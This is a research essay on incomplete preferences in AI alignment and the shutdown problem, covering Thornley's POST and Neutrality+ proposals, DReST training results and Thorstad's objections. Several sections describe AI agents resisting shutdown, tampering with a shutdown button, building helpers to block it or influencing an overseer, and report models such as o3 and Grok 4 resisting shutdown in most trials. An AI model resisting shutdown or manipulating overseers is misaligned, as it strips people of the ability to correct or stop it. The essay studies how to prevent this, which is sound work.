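Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two functions. This has the same form as the formula for a person who makes random errors, except that her apparent errors are larger when the two functions disagree.

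In the running example, let t be 0.5 and τ be 0.1. On average, A and B are both worth 6 to her and A+ is worth 7. She always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better on both functions, but she picks A+ over B only about 76 per cent of the time, although the average difference is the same. A system that assumes one utility function will conclude that she wrongly picks B about a quarter of the time. If it is certain of its estimate, it will choose A+ for her without asking, even though A+ is 6 points worse than B on the second function and she never judged A+ to be worth that loss.

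The proof depends on the weight changing between choices. With a fixed weight, she would look perfectly rational, and the system would learn a complete ranking that she does not have.

Benavoli and colleagues call current training procedures "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. The proof shows that the data can misrepresent people, but not how much harm this does in practice. That would depend on how many comparisons involve options people cannot rank, and how often a trained model acts on those comparisons.

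### Learning several utility functions

Their proposed remedy is to let the person keep both options and to learn more than one utility function from her answers. In their example, the options are points on a line from 1 to 9. She keeps only 6.8 when offered 2.8 and 6.8, because it is better on both of her functions. When the choice is between 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is better on a different function.

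The system starts with a Gaussian process for each function, which is a probability distribution over curves where nearby options tend to have similar values. It then rules out curves that conflict with her answers. If she keeps two options, neither can be better on both functions. If she rejects an option, at least one option she kept must be as good or better on each function. After 100 choices among 60 options, the system had recovered the shape of both functions.

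This shows that the method can work on artificial data when the system knows there are two functions. But her choices show only how each function orders the options, so the distances between values depend partly on the system's starting assumptions. Those distances matter when the system decides whether to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues also extend their theorem to a person with several utility functions, who keeps the status quo unless she prefers the proposed act. They state that if she is rational, deferring is never worse than both acting and doing nothing, but they add that the results hold only where one option is better than the other. This restriction matters. Suppose the status quo, C, is worth (5, 5) to her, and the system thinks its act is equally likely to be worth (11, 3) or (3, 9). She will keep C in both cases, because she prefers neither result to it. Deferring therefore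 gives (5, 5), while acting gives an average of (7, 6), which is better on both functions.

The system has the same reason to act as an agent has to take the right-hand box in Hare's case of two opaque boxes. If it maximises expected value on each function, it may override a rational person whose preferences it has modelled correctly. If she can say that she cannot compare options, the system will not mistake gaps in her preferences for errors, but it may still not let her decide.

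### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that better models of preferences would solve only part of the problem. They criticise an approach they call preferentist. It assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function and that expected-utility maximisation is the standard for rational agents, and it aims to make AI systems satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

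Many AI systems learn preferences with a formula in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of c).

When β is 0, choices are completely random, and as β grows, they approach perfect maximisation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from this model systematically. For example, they avoid losses more than it predicts and misjudge very small probabilities. Learning a person's biases together with her preferences doesn't fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations of her choices cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that she is trying to get what she likes least.

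The formula also treats a person's inability to rank two options as indifference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with several numbers or a range. Another possibility is a CP-net, a diagram that records what someone prefers about one feature when certain others stay the same.

But they also think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, sometimes only when faced with a choice, and may construct different ones in another context. Learning a reward function is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Someone may be happy to trade price against delivery time when she buys a printer, but not to trade her mother's care against her own career.

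Their alternative is to align each system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A general assistant, for example, should follow the norms of a good assistant. These norms can guide the system when a person cannot rank the options. A good travel agent might pick a seat for a client who has no preference, but would not choose between two countries for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics briefly and do not claim to prove any one thesis. Their case against a single complete ranking is strong because it rests only on the claim that people have values they cannot put on one scale. Their case for norms is less developed. Norms can also conflict or leave a question open, and a system still has to learn what its user wants to help her. Preferences could therefore remain essential evidence even if satisfying them is not the final goal.

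### Completing a person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong takes the opposite approach and turns someone's incomplete and partly contradictory preferences into one utility function. He starts with partial preferences, which *Toy model piece #4* (2019) defines by pairing each possible world with a worse one that differs in some key respect. For example, a world might be better than the same world with one fewer person. Such a preference leaves many pairs of worlds unranked.

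*Toy model piece #5* (2019) gives a method for combining them. Each partial preference has a weight, which states how far apart two outcomes should be and how much that distance matters. The method picks the utility function whose distances are closest to these, by minimising a weighted sum of squared differences. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences put X and Z 2 points apart, but the third puts them only 1 point apart. If the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z are both d, the method minimises

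2 × (1 − d)² + (1 − 2d)²,

which gives d = 2/3. X and Z end up 4/3 apart.

This is a reasonable compromise between conflicting comparisons. It does not determine how groups of outcomes compare when no chain of comparisons connects them, so Armstrong adds a rule that every such group has the same average utility. He explains in a comment on *Toy model piece #5* that there is no information to distinguish between the groups.

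In the running example, A+ is one point above A and B+ is one point above B. The rule assigns −0.5 to A and B and 0.5 to A+ and B+, so it treats the person as indifferent between A and B when they actually cannot rank them.

The result also depends on how finely we describe the options. Suppose we add two copies of A that are worse by an amount too small to matter. They pull down the average of A's group, so the rule raises the whole group. A moves to about −0.25 and A+ to about 0.75, which puts A above B and A+ above B+, although nobody has compared the A options with the B options. A commenter on *Toy model piece #1* found the same problem in an earlier version of the method, using copies of a world that differed by the position of one atom. Armstrong replied that all the preferences in one partial preference had equal weight, so it could not contain extremely weak ones. The later method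 allows different weights, but even a preference with a tiny weight changes the average.

*Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) tests the method on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot dislikes it when an egg moves along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Setting the averages equal therefore gives an egg at the start of the belt a positive value, though common sense suggests the value should start at zero and fall as the egg moves. Armstrong admits that these are "very odd values". He removes them by giving the robot a further preference that only comparisons involving the sorting bins should count. The averaging rule could not supply this information about what the robot wanted.

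### When to fill a gap, ask or leave it open

A system can safely fill a gap in a person's preferences when it matters little how the gap is filled. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish people who cannot rank two options because they have several utility functions from people who have one function but cannot tell close values apart. If a person cannot tell two brands of printer paper apart, the system loses almost nothing by picking either. If she cannot rank A against B because her utility functions disagree, picking A leaves her 7 points worse off on the second function. She answers "cannot compare" in both cases, so the system needs to know why.

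The system should ask the person when she may have an answer that it doesn't know. Suppose it thinks she weighs the two functions consistently, but is unsure whether her weight on the first is 0.7 or 0.3. At 0.7, A is worth 7.6 and B is worth 4.8. At 0.3, A is worth 4.4 and B is worth 7.2. If both weights are equally likely, choosing without asking gives an average of 6.0, while asking gives 7.4. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the time it takes her is worth less than 1.4 points. If she has no settled weight, the same question can't reveal one, and insisting on an answer would only produce a random choice or a ranking she doesn't endorse.

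If she has the relevant facts and still cannot rank the options, the system should record the gap and leave an important choice to her. Keeping the status quo whenever she has no preference can give up an improvement on both functions, as the case of C showed, so it is not always a neutral way to leave the choice to her. The system could describe the gamble and ask whether she wants it to go ahead before either of them learns the result. She might accept it even though she would keep C over each possible result.

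If every message carries a penalty, a system that is certain of a person's utilities will never defer to her, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep control not to penalise the system for asking. With a third possible answer, 30 comparisons can produce about 200 trillion different sets of answers instead of about one billion. The extra detail can reveal gaps in her preferences, but the system has to estimate several functions from it, which is harder than estimating one. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a system to be less certain and to defer more often, though their deferral experiment did not measure this.

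Someone who answers many questions for pay may say "cannot compare" to avoid a difficult judgement. Testers can check some of these answers with the small-improvement test, but each check adds at least one question. It makes sense to use those questions on comparisons where a wrong ranking would be harmful.

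## Using preferential gaps to make an agent accept shutdown

In the off-switch game, a system defers to a person only while it is unsure what she wants. Work on the shutdown problem looks for an agent that would accept shutdown even if it were confident and wrong. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements for such an agent:

- It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
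- It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is not at risk of violating the first two requirements, because it doesn't represent the possibility of being switched off. An agent that browses the web and runs code might represent that possibility, and it could usually achieve more by staying on.

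Developers could try to train an agent never to tamper with the shutdown button. In the online post *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. Developers might fail to notice some kinds of tampering, and the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds they had penalised. It might also fake an aversion to tampering until training ended. He therefore looks for preferences that give the agent no reason to tamper.

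### Why an agent would tamper with the button

Thornley models an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause the press. These actions change only the probability of a press. His First Theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
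- Its preferences are transitive.
- It finds a higher chance of a better lottery better.
- It stays indifferent when probability moves between lotteries that it is indifferent between.
- It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- It does not care about tampering for its own sake, only about what follows.

Suppose the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed is 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press, because this raises its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 per cent, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. According to the theorem, agents that meet the six conditions and have either preference always act on that preference.

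Thornley's other two theorems show that such preferences are harder to avoid. Roughly, an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. An agent patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. An agent can reliably leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley uses the conditions as a checklist for designers. At first glance, he found no condition that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

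### How Completeness makes the agent care

The condition Thornley settled on is Completeness. He illustrates the problem with an agent that makes money. It must prefer a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1, or it would be useless. He then compares both with a short run, in which someone presses the button earlier.

If an agent with complete preferences doesn't prefer either of two options, it is indifferent between them, and any small improvement to one will make it prefer that one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the short run and a long run that earns $2. It must then prefer a long run that earns $3 to the short run, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. It must also prefer the short run to a long run that earns $1, which gives it a reason to cause shutdown.

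A designer could set the agent's utilities so that stopping and continuing were exactly equal in value, but the agent would no longer be indifferent once it found a way to earn one more dollar.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's sequence of states and actions until it shuts down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The table shows which trajectory a money-making POST-agent prefers in each pair.

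| | Short, $1 | Short, $2 | Long, $1 | Long, $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, $1 | – | Short, $2 | Neither | Neither |
| Short, $2 | Short, $2 | – | Neither | Neither |
| Long, $1 | Neither | Neither | – | Long, $9 |
| Long, $9 | Neither | Neither | Long, $9 | – |

These gaps are wider than the one between A and B in the earlier example, where the agent preferred A once A gained more than 7 points on each scale. No improvement to a long trajectory makes a POST-agent prefer it to a short one. Trajectories of each length therefore form a separate class, as Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

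In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use a reward called DReST to train such an agent. The reward falls when the agent repeatedly chooses the same trajectory length.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Outside training, an agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley therefore needs a version of POST for lotteries. He calls two lotteries same-length if they give a positive probability to the same set of lengths, even if the probabilities differ. His version, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, follows from POST and three other assumptions.

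Negative Dominance, the principle that can conflict with Independence, applies to lotteries whose trajectories have no length in common. A POST-agent has no preference between any trajectory in one lottery and any trajectory in the other, so under this principle it cannot prefer either lottery.

Lotteries that share only some lengths need the other two assumptions. One is that preferences never form a cycle. The other, Non-Arbitrariness, is that if the agent ranks any lotteries of this kind, it must rank the clearest cases, in which one lottery is very likely to give a better trajectory and never gives a worse one. Thornley's example has three equally likely states:

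| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, $3 | Short, $3 | Short, $3 |
| 2 | Short, $2 | Short, $2 | Long, $5 |
| 3 | Short, $1 | Long, $4 | Long, $4 |
| 4 | Long, $3 | Long, $3 | Long, $3 |
| 5 | Short, $5 | Long, $2 | Long, $2 |
| 6 | Short, $4 | Short, $4 | Long, $1 |

Each lottery gives a better trajectory than the next in two states and an unranked one in the third, and lottery 6 compares with lottery 1 in the same way. If being better in two states out of three were enough for a preference, the agent's preferences would form a cycle. With more states, the same construction produces a cycle for any required probability of being better that is less than 1. The agent therefore cannot rank lotteries that share only some lengths.

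### Refusing to pay for a different length

Thornley's next assumption is that an agent with no preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to move probability between them. This condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose an ice-cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by the spin of a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. The seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, and he expects competent agents to do the same.

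He also expects training to produce this behaviour. If a user doesn't mind which of two identical cups of coffee they get, an agent that bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand cup wastes the user's money, so training will penalise it.

ILPACS is more demanding than these examples suggest. The agent in the running example has no preference between A, at (10, 2), and B, at (3, 9). An even lottery over them has expected scores of (6.5, 5.5). Suppose the agent could give up one point on every score to raise the chance of B to 90 per cent. The new lottery would have expected scores of (2.7, 7.3), which is worse on the first scale and better on the second, so the agent would have no preference between the two lotteries, but ILPACS requires it to refuse the trade.

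An agent with a set of utility functions could therefore satisfy POST and still sometimes resist shutdown. If the functions disagreed without limit about the value of a longer run, some would always favour resisting, and the agent would have no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown. Preventing resistance therefore takes more than preferential gaps, and ILPACS provides much of what else is needed.

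ILPACS and the condition on same-length lotteries together imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Under Neutrality, if two lotteries are same-length, and one is better given some length and at least as good given every other length, the agent chooses that one. The proof splits each lottery into parts by length. The agent has no preference between parts of different lengths, so it will not accept a worse part in exchange for a change in the parts' probabilities.

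For example, suppose the agent can leave the button alone or spend one unit of value resisting shutdown:

| | Short run | Long run | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10, with probability 0.5 | 20, with probability 0.5 | 15 |
| Resist | 9, with probability 0.1 | 19, with probability 0.9 | 18 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown because resisting makes a long run much more likely. A neutral agent leaves the shutdown button alone because resisting is worse whether the run is short or long.

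Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. When it does, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. If the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it will not resist in these cases.

### The step to Neutrality+

Neutrality does not settle choices in which each option is better at a different length. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, while an investment earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better in a short run and the second in a long one. To choose between them, the agent must compare a dollar in a short run with a dollar in a long one. Thornley adds the following conditions:

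- Among lotteries that all have one particular length, the agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including Completeness. Each length l therefore has its own utility function, u_l.
- The agent's indifference between certain lotteries puts these functions on a common scale. For example, it might be indifferent between an even chance of "short, $1" or "long, $0" and an even chance of "short, $0" or "long, $1". A dollar then counts equally at both lengths.
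- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries with the same probabilities of each length, it stays indifferent when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The converse also holds.

With Neutrality, these conditions imply Neutrality+. Write X_l for lottery X given that the run has length l. If X and Y are same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

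Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths. The probability of each length does not appear in the formula. In the button example, leaving scores 10 + 20 = 30 and resisting scores 9 + 19 = 28.

The investment example illustrates the proof. Investing gives $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one, or (0, 3), while taking $1 now gives (1, 1). A third lottery, in which both lengths are equally likely, gives (0, 2.5). By Neutrality, the agent prefers the investment to this lottery. Moving 1.25 from the long run to the short one turns the third lottery into (1.25, 1.25). The agent is indifferent to this change because of the common scale. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.25, 1.25) to (1, 1). By transitivity, it therefore prefers the investment to taking $1 now.

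Thornley last revised the paper in July 2026, and the abstract of that version still claims that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+.

### Gaps in training, complete preferences in use

POST makes an agent's preferences incomplete, but Neutrality+ gives it complete preferences over same-length lotteries, meaning lotteries that share the same set of possible run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world will only ever face lotteries of this kind. For example, allowing shutdown might give a 99 per cent chance of a short run and a 1 per cent chance of a long one. Resisting might reverse those probabilities, but both lengths would still be possible.

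His reason is that an agent should never give any length a probability of zero. If it did, and it updated its probabilities in the usual way, no evidence could raise that probability. The agent would also be willing to bet everything against that length for no gain.

Developers therefore create the gaps by giving the agent choices between runs of different lengths in training, where it can know how long each run will last. In deployment, the agent does not face these choices, but the gaps still make it ignore the probability of each length. A small-improvement test on the options it faces there would find no gaps.

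This approach depends on the agent never being certain that resisting shutdown would work. If it were certain, resisting and not resisting would no longer be same-length options, so it would have no preference between them and might resist. A finite agent may round very small probabilities to zero, so developers would have to check that it does not do this to the probabilities of trajectory lengths.

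### What the agent gives up

A Neutrality+ agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain she cannot affect when she dies. She would still save money and pursue long projects, but would see no point in trying to live longer. Unlike her, the agent can have accurate beliefs about its influence over when it is shut down, because it does not care about that influence.

The agent can also protect itself from accidents. Thornley measures length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so a robot hit by a car has not shut down in this sense. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot expects the signal at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it is equally likely to collect 4 units or none, an average of 2. If it waits one step for the cars to pass, it collects 3, so it waits.

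However, ignoring probabilities can lower the agent's expected earnings. In the investment example, the agent invests even if it has a 99 per cent chance of shutting down before the money arrives. Investing then earns 3 cents on average, while the other action earns $1. Designers can give each length a different weight by changing the common scale, so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were likely. But those weights stay the same when the agent learns that shutdown has become more or less likely.

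Thornley acknowledges that such agents can be reckless. In his example, honest work earns the user $1 now and almost certainly lets the agent earn another $100 later. Stealing earns $2 now but almost certainly leads people to shut the agent down before it can earn the $100. The expected earnings are $100 for work and $3 for theft. A neutral agent steals anyway, because theft earns a dollar more than work for any given shutdown time.

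He replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it, for example to dislike breaking the law. Developers would then have to get only POST right on the first attempt and could correct the agent's other preferences later. This helps with mistakes that people notice and can undo, but retraining does not reverse the harm from a reckless act.

Thorstad thinks the loss of usefulness is too great to accept without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown. In his example, an agent collects coins in a small grid for two steps, or for five if it first reaches a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent extends the run to collect more coins, but a neutral agent has no preference for doing so, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay her taxes because she would be richer that way whether or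 not she went to jail.

Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails for people because they prefer one of the two outcomes, such as staying out of jail. A POST-agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. This is a defense of the agent's consistency, but its user would still lose the coins.

### Cases in which it might still resist

An agent could also block shutdown by accident. For example, a paperclip-making agent might build its factory on the site of the only shutdown button because that site is the most convenient. Thornley proposes providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

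The agent might also create other agents to help it, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to copy itself, because copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too. Removing neutrality while keeping the agent's abilities would probably take a separate training process, which people could watch for. His reply does not cover an agent that hands work to an existing AI system that was never neutral.

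The case is harder when surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that resists makes none in a short run but, if it keeps running, expects to be powerful enough to make 10. Neutrality does not settle this choice, and with equal scales Neutrality+ favours resisting, by a total of 10 to 4.

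Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist with as few resources as possible and almost certainly fail. This is plausible if resistance takes a lot of resources, but less so if the agent could block shutdown with a single command. He adds that people can penalize resistance, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

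Another problem comes from commitments made before the agent receives some news. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether a long run earns $2 or $5 in total. A short run earns $2 and can occur only if the coin lands on the side that makes $5 possible. The agent can build a robot that will prevent early shutdown if the coin lands that way:

| | Short run, $2 | Long run, $2 | Long run, $5 | Average in a long run |
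|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

The robot doesn't change the value of a short run but raises the average value of a long one, so a neutral agent builds it if it's free. If the robot costs $1, the average value falls to $1 for a short run and $2.33 for a long one, and a Neutrality+ agent doesn't build it. With equal scales, the robot must cost more than about 42 cents to stop the agent from building it. Thornley adds that the method that takes the fewest resources will probably be easy to notice, because the agent won't use resources to hide it.

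Such cases also make neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom behind the multi-utility theorem. This may give them a reason to change their own preferences, since Gustafsson has a money pump for Independence as well as one for Completeness. Resolute choice and similar rules can protect an agent with preferential gaps from losses, but Petersen's theorems do not show that an agent will keep preferences that violate Independence. Thornley instead relies on such changes being difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice. He also expects the change that benefits the agent most to be fairly harmless, because it would make the agent shut down at once unless it received the best news. Whether the agent keeps satisfying POST therefore depends partly on how easily it can modify itself.

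### Preferences after a request to shut down

Thorstad also questions how much the First Theorem shows about dangerous agents. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference before the command does not predict what it does afterwards. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

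A request could change the agent's preferences in two ways. One is by changing its beliefs. Suppose continuing is worth 20 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 10. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, continuing is worth about 19. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5 per cent, continuing is worth

(0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × −1,000) = −31,

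and the agent should shut down.

The agent may also care about obeying the request itself. It would then not be indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button after someone asked it to stop, which would violate the last of the theorem's six conditions. Thorstad grants that developers may fail to make agents do everything people want, but thinks it is a much larger step to conclude that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

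This is a good objection to using the theorem alone as evidence that catastrophic agents will resist shutdown. It does not refute the theorem, because an agent whose beliefs change after a request still acts on its new preference about the button. It also does not guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown. The change in beliefs helps only if the agent regards the outcome as bad and trusts the judgement of the person making the request. A desire to obey helps only if training instils it reliably, which Thornley doubts.

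The experiments that Thorstad discusses suggest that telling a model to comply with shutdown reduces resistance but does not always eliminate it. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. None of these models had to choose between shutting down and causing serious harm.

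### Putting the instruction above the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game and build the shutdown request into the agent's options. Each act is a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if the system shuts down and 0 if it does not, and x is what it does otherwise. The person sends the shutdown instruction along with her choices between acts. Among other things, they require that preferences about the task not depend on preferences about shutdown, and vice versa.

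A lexicographic ranking meets this requirement. It ranks acts first by whether they obey the instruction, and by task value only when they tie on obedience, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Such a ranking is non-Archimedean, so no amount of task value can make up for disobeying.

With a single utility function for the task, this ranking is complete but violates Continuity. Suppose the agent ranks obeying with a task value of 1 above obeying with a task value of 0, and both above disobeying with a task value of 1,000. A lottery between the best and worst of these options is worse than the middle one if it carries any risk of disobedience, and is the same as the best option if it carries none, so no such lottery is exactly as good as the middle option.

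This strictness can make an agent much less useful when it is uncertain. Suppose one plan obeys with probability 0.999999 and completes the task, while another obeys with probability 0.9999991 and achieves nothing. If the agent ranks plans first by their probability of obeying, it must choose the second. It could spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it had understood the instruction.

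The ranking could also give the agent a reason to influence the instruction. In the game, the person sends her message before the agent acts, but a real agent might be able to affect what she sends. If it were 99.9 per cent sure it could carry out an order to shut down but only 99 per cent sure it could carry out an order to continue, this ranking would favour causing her to order a shutdown. A POST-agent has no preference between runs that end at different times, so it lacks this particular motive.

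Developers could reduce the loss in task performance by having the agent treat very small differences in the probability of obeying as ties. They would then have to decide how much extra risk of disobedience to accept for better performance, whereas a strict ranking allows none.

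## Training and measuring agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley's proposal requires an agent with no preference about how long it runs, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always picks the same length. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they bring more reward. Suppose an agent moves around a gridworld, a small board of squares, and collects coins. It shuts down after two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button, shutdown comes one step later, and it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. If it presses the button with probability p, its expected reward is

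4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

The agent's expected reward is highest when p, its probability of pressing the button, is 1, so training pushes it towards pressing the button every time. If the coins were worth the same, every value of p would earn the same expected reward, and training would give the agent no reason to keep choosing at random.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced the DReST reward to change this. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a series. In each run, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

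λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the run's position in the series, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the discount.

The table shows the first few rewards when λ is 0.9 and the agent always takes the best coin for the length it has chosen.

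| Run | Lengths of earlier runs | Reward for a long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Long | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Long, long | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 3 | Long, short | 1 | 1 |

Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the long run would earn about 15.9. One that chose it nine times out of ten would earn about 22.9 on average, and one that chose by tossing a fair coin before each run would earn about 32.7 on average.

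An agent that remembered its earlier runs could do better without randomising. For example, 16 long runs followed by 16 short ones would earn about 36.9. The designers therefore make every run in a series look the same to the agent and give it no record of earlier runs, so it has to use the same probabilities each time. Thornley and colleagues proved that under this restriction, the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in every run.

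### Two scores

The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of unpredictability:

−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

The usefulness score compares what the agent collects with the best possible result for the length it chose:

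Σ Pr(l) × (average collected at length l) / (most it could collect at length l).

An agent that splits its runs evenly and always takes the best coin scores 1. If it took only the coin worth 2 in its long runs, it would score (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

The neutrality score measures what an agent does when it can simply pick how long it runs. A high score is not the same as satisfying Neutrality, the condition that the agent won't give anything up to change the odds of shutdown.

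### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents that stored their action probabilities for each situation in a table, with a separate agent for each of nine gridworlds. In the main gridworld, agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both kinds of agent learned to collect the best coins for the lengths they chose, and they needed about the same number of runs to learn this.

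Outside a gridworld, developers may not know m, the best possible result for each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tried not dividing by it. They varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's. The agent chose the length with the more valuable coin more often, but its neutrality score stayed above 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11.

An agent that relies on a lookup table learns nothing it can use in a new gridworld. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks in April 2026 and tested them in gridworlds they had not seen. They designed 34 gridworlds for training and made 976 by reflecting, rotating and shifting them. They trained with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the average scores.

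| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents stayed fairly neutral in new gridworlds, and training on a wider variety of gridworlds made them much more neutral. When Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents on all 976 gridworlds, the agents scored 0.81 for neutrality in new ones after 20 million steps, compared with 0.52 when they trained on only the 34 original gridworlds. An agent that split its runs 79 to 21 in every gridworld would score about 0.75.

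The DReST agents also had higher usefulness scores than ordinary agents in new gridworlds, by 11 per cent with PPO and about 17 per cent with A2C (the paper's abstract gives 18). Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing between run lengths at random stops an agent from memorising its training gridworlds, as other kinds of randomness in training can. The scoring method might also explain some of the difference. Ordinary agents settled on one length in each gridworld. If this was usually the longer one, and long runs are harder to play well, DReST agents could score higher just by spending more time in short runs. Separate scores for each length would show whether they had become more skilful.

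### Results in language models

In the April experiments, Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of a gridworld with a button and two coins. They tested it on 1,000 descriptions with higher coin values than any in training. After DReST training, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option. A version trained with an ordinary reward chose the best long run every time.

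The coin in the long run was always worth 1 to 25 points more, so by the small-improvement test, the nearly even split looks more like a preferential gap than indifference. A breakdown by the size of the difference would be better evidence, because the average doesn't show whether the split shifts towards long runs when the difference is large.

Cullen and colleagues then tested whether the model would give up coins to delay shutdown. In one example, if the model left a human overseer alone, it had a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of a late one with 46. If it influenced the overseer, it had a 25 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 per cent chance of a late one with 30. Influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, but leaves the model with fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late.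 The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91 per cent of 100 such cases, and the DReST model did so in 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned to answer at random would also score close to 50 per cent.

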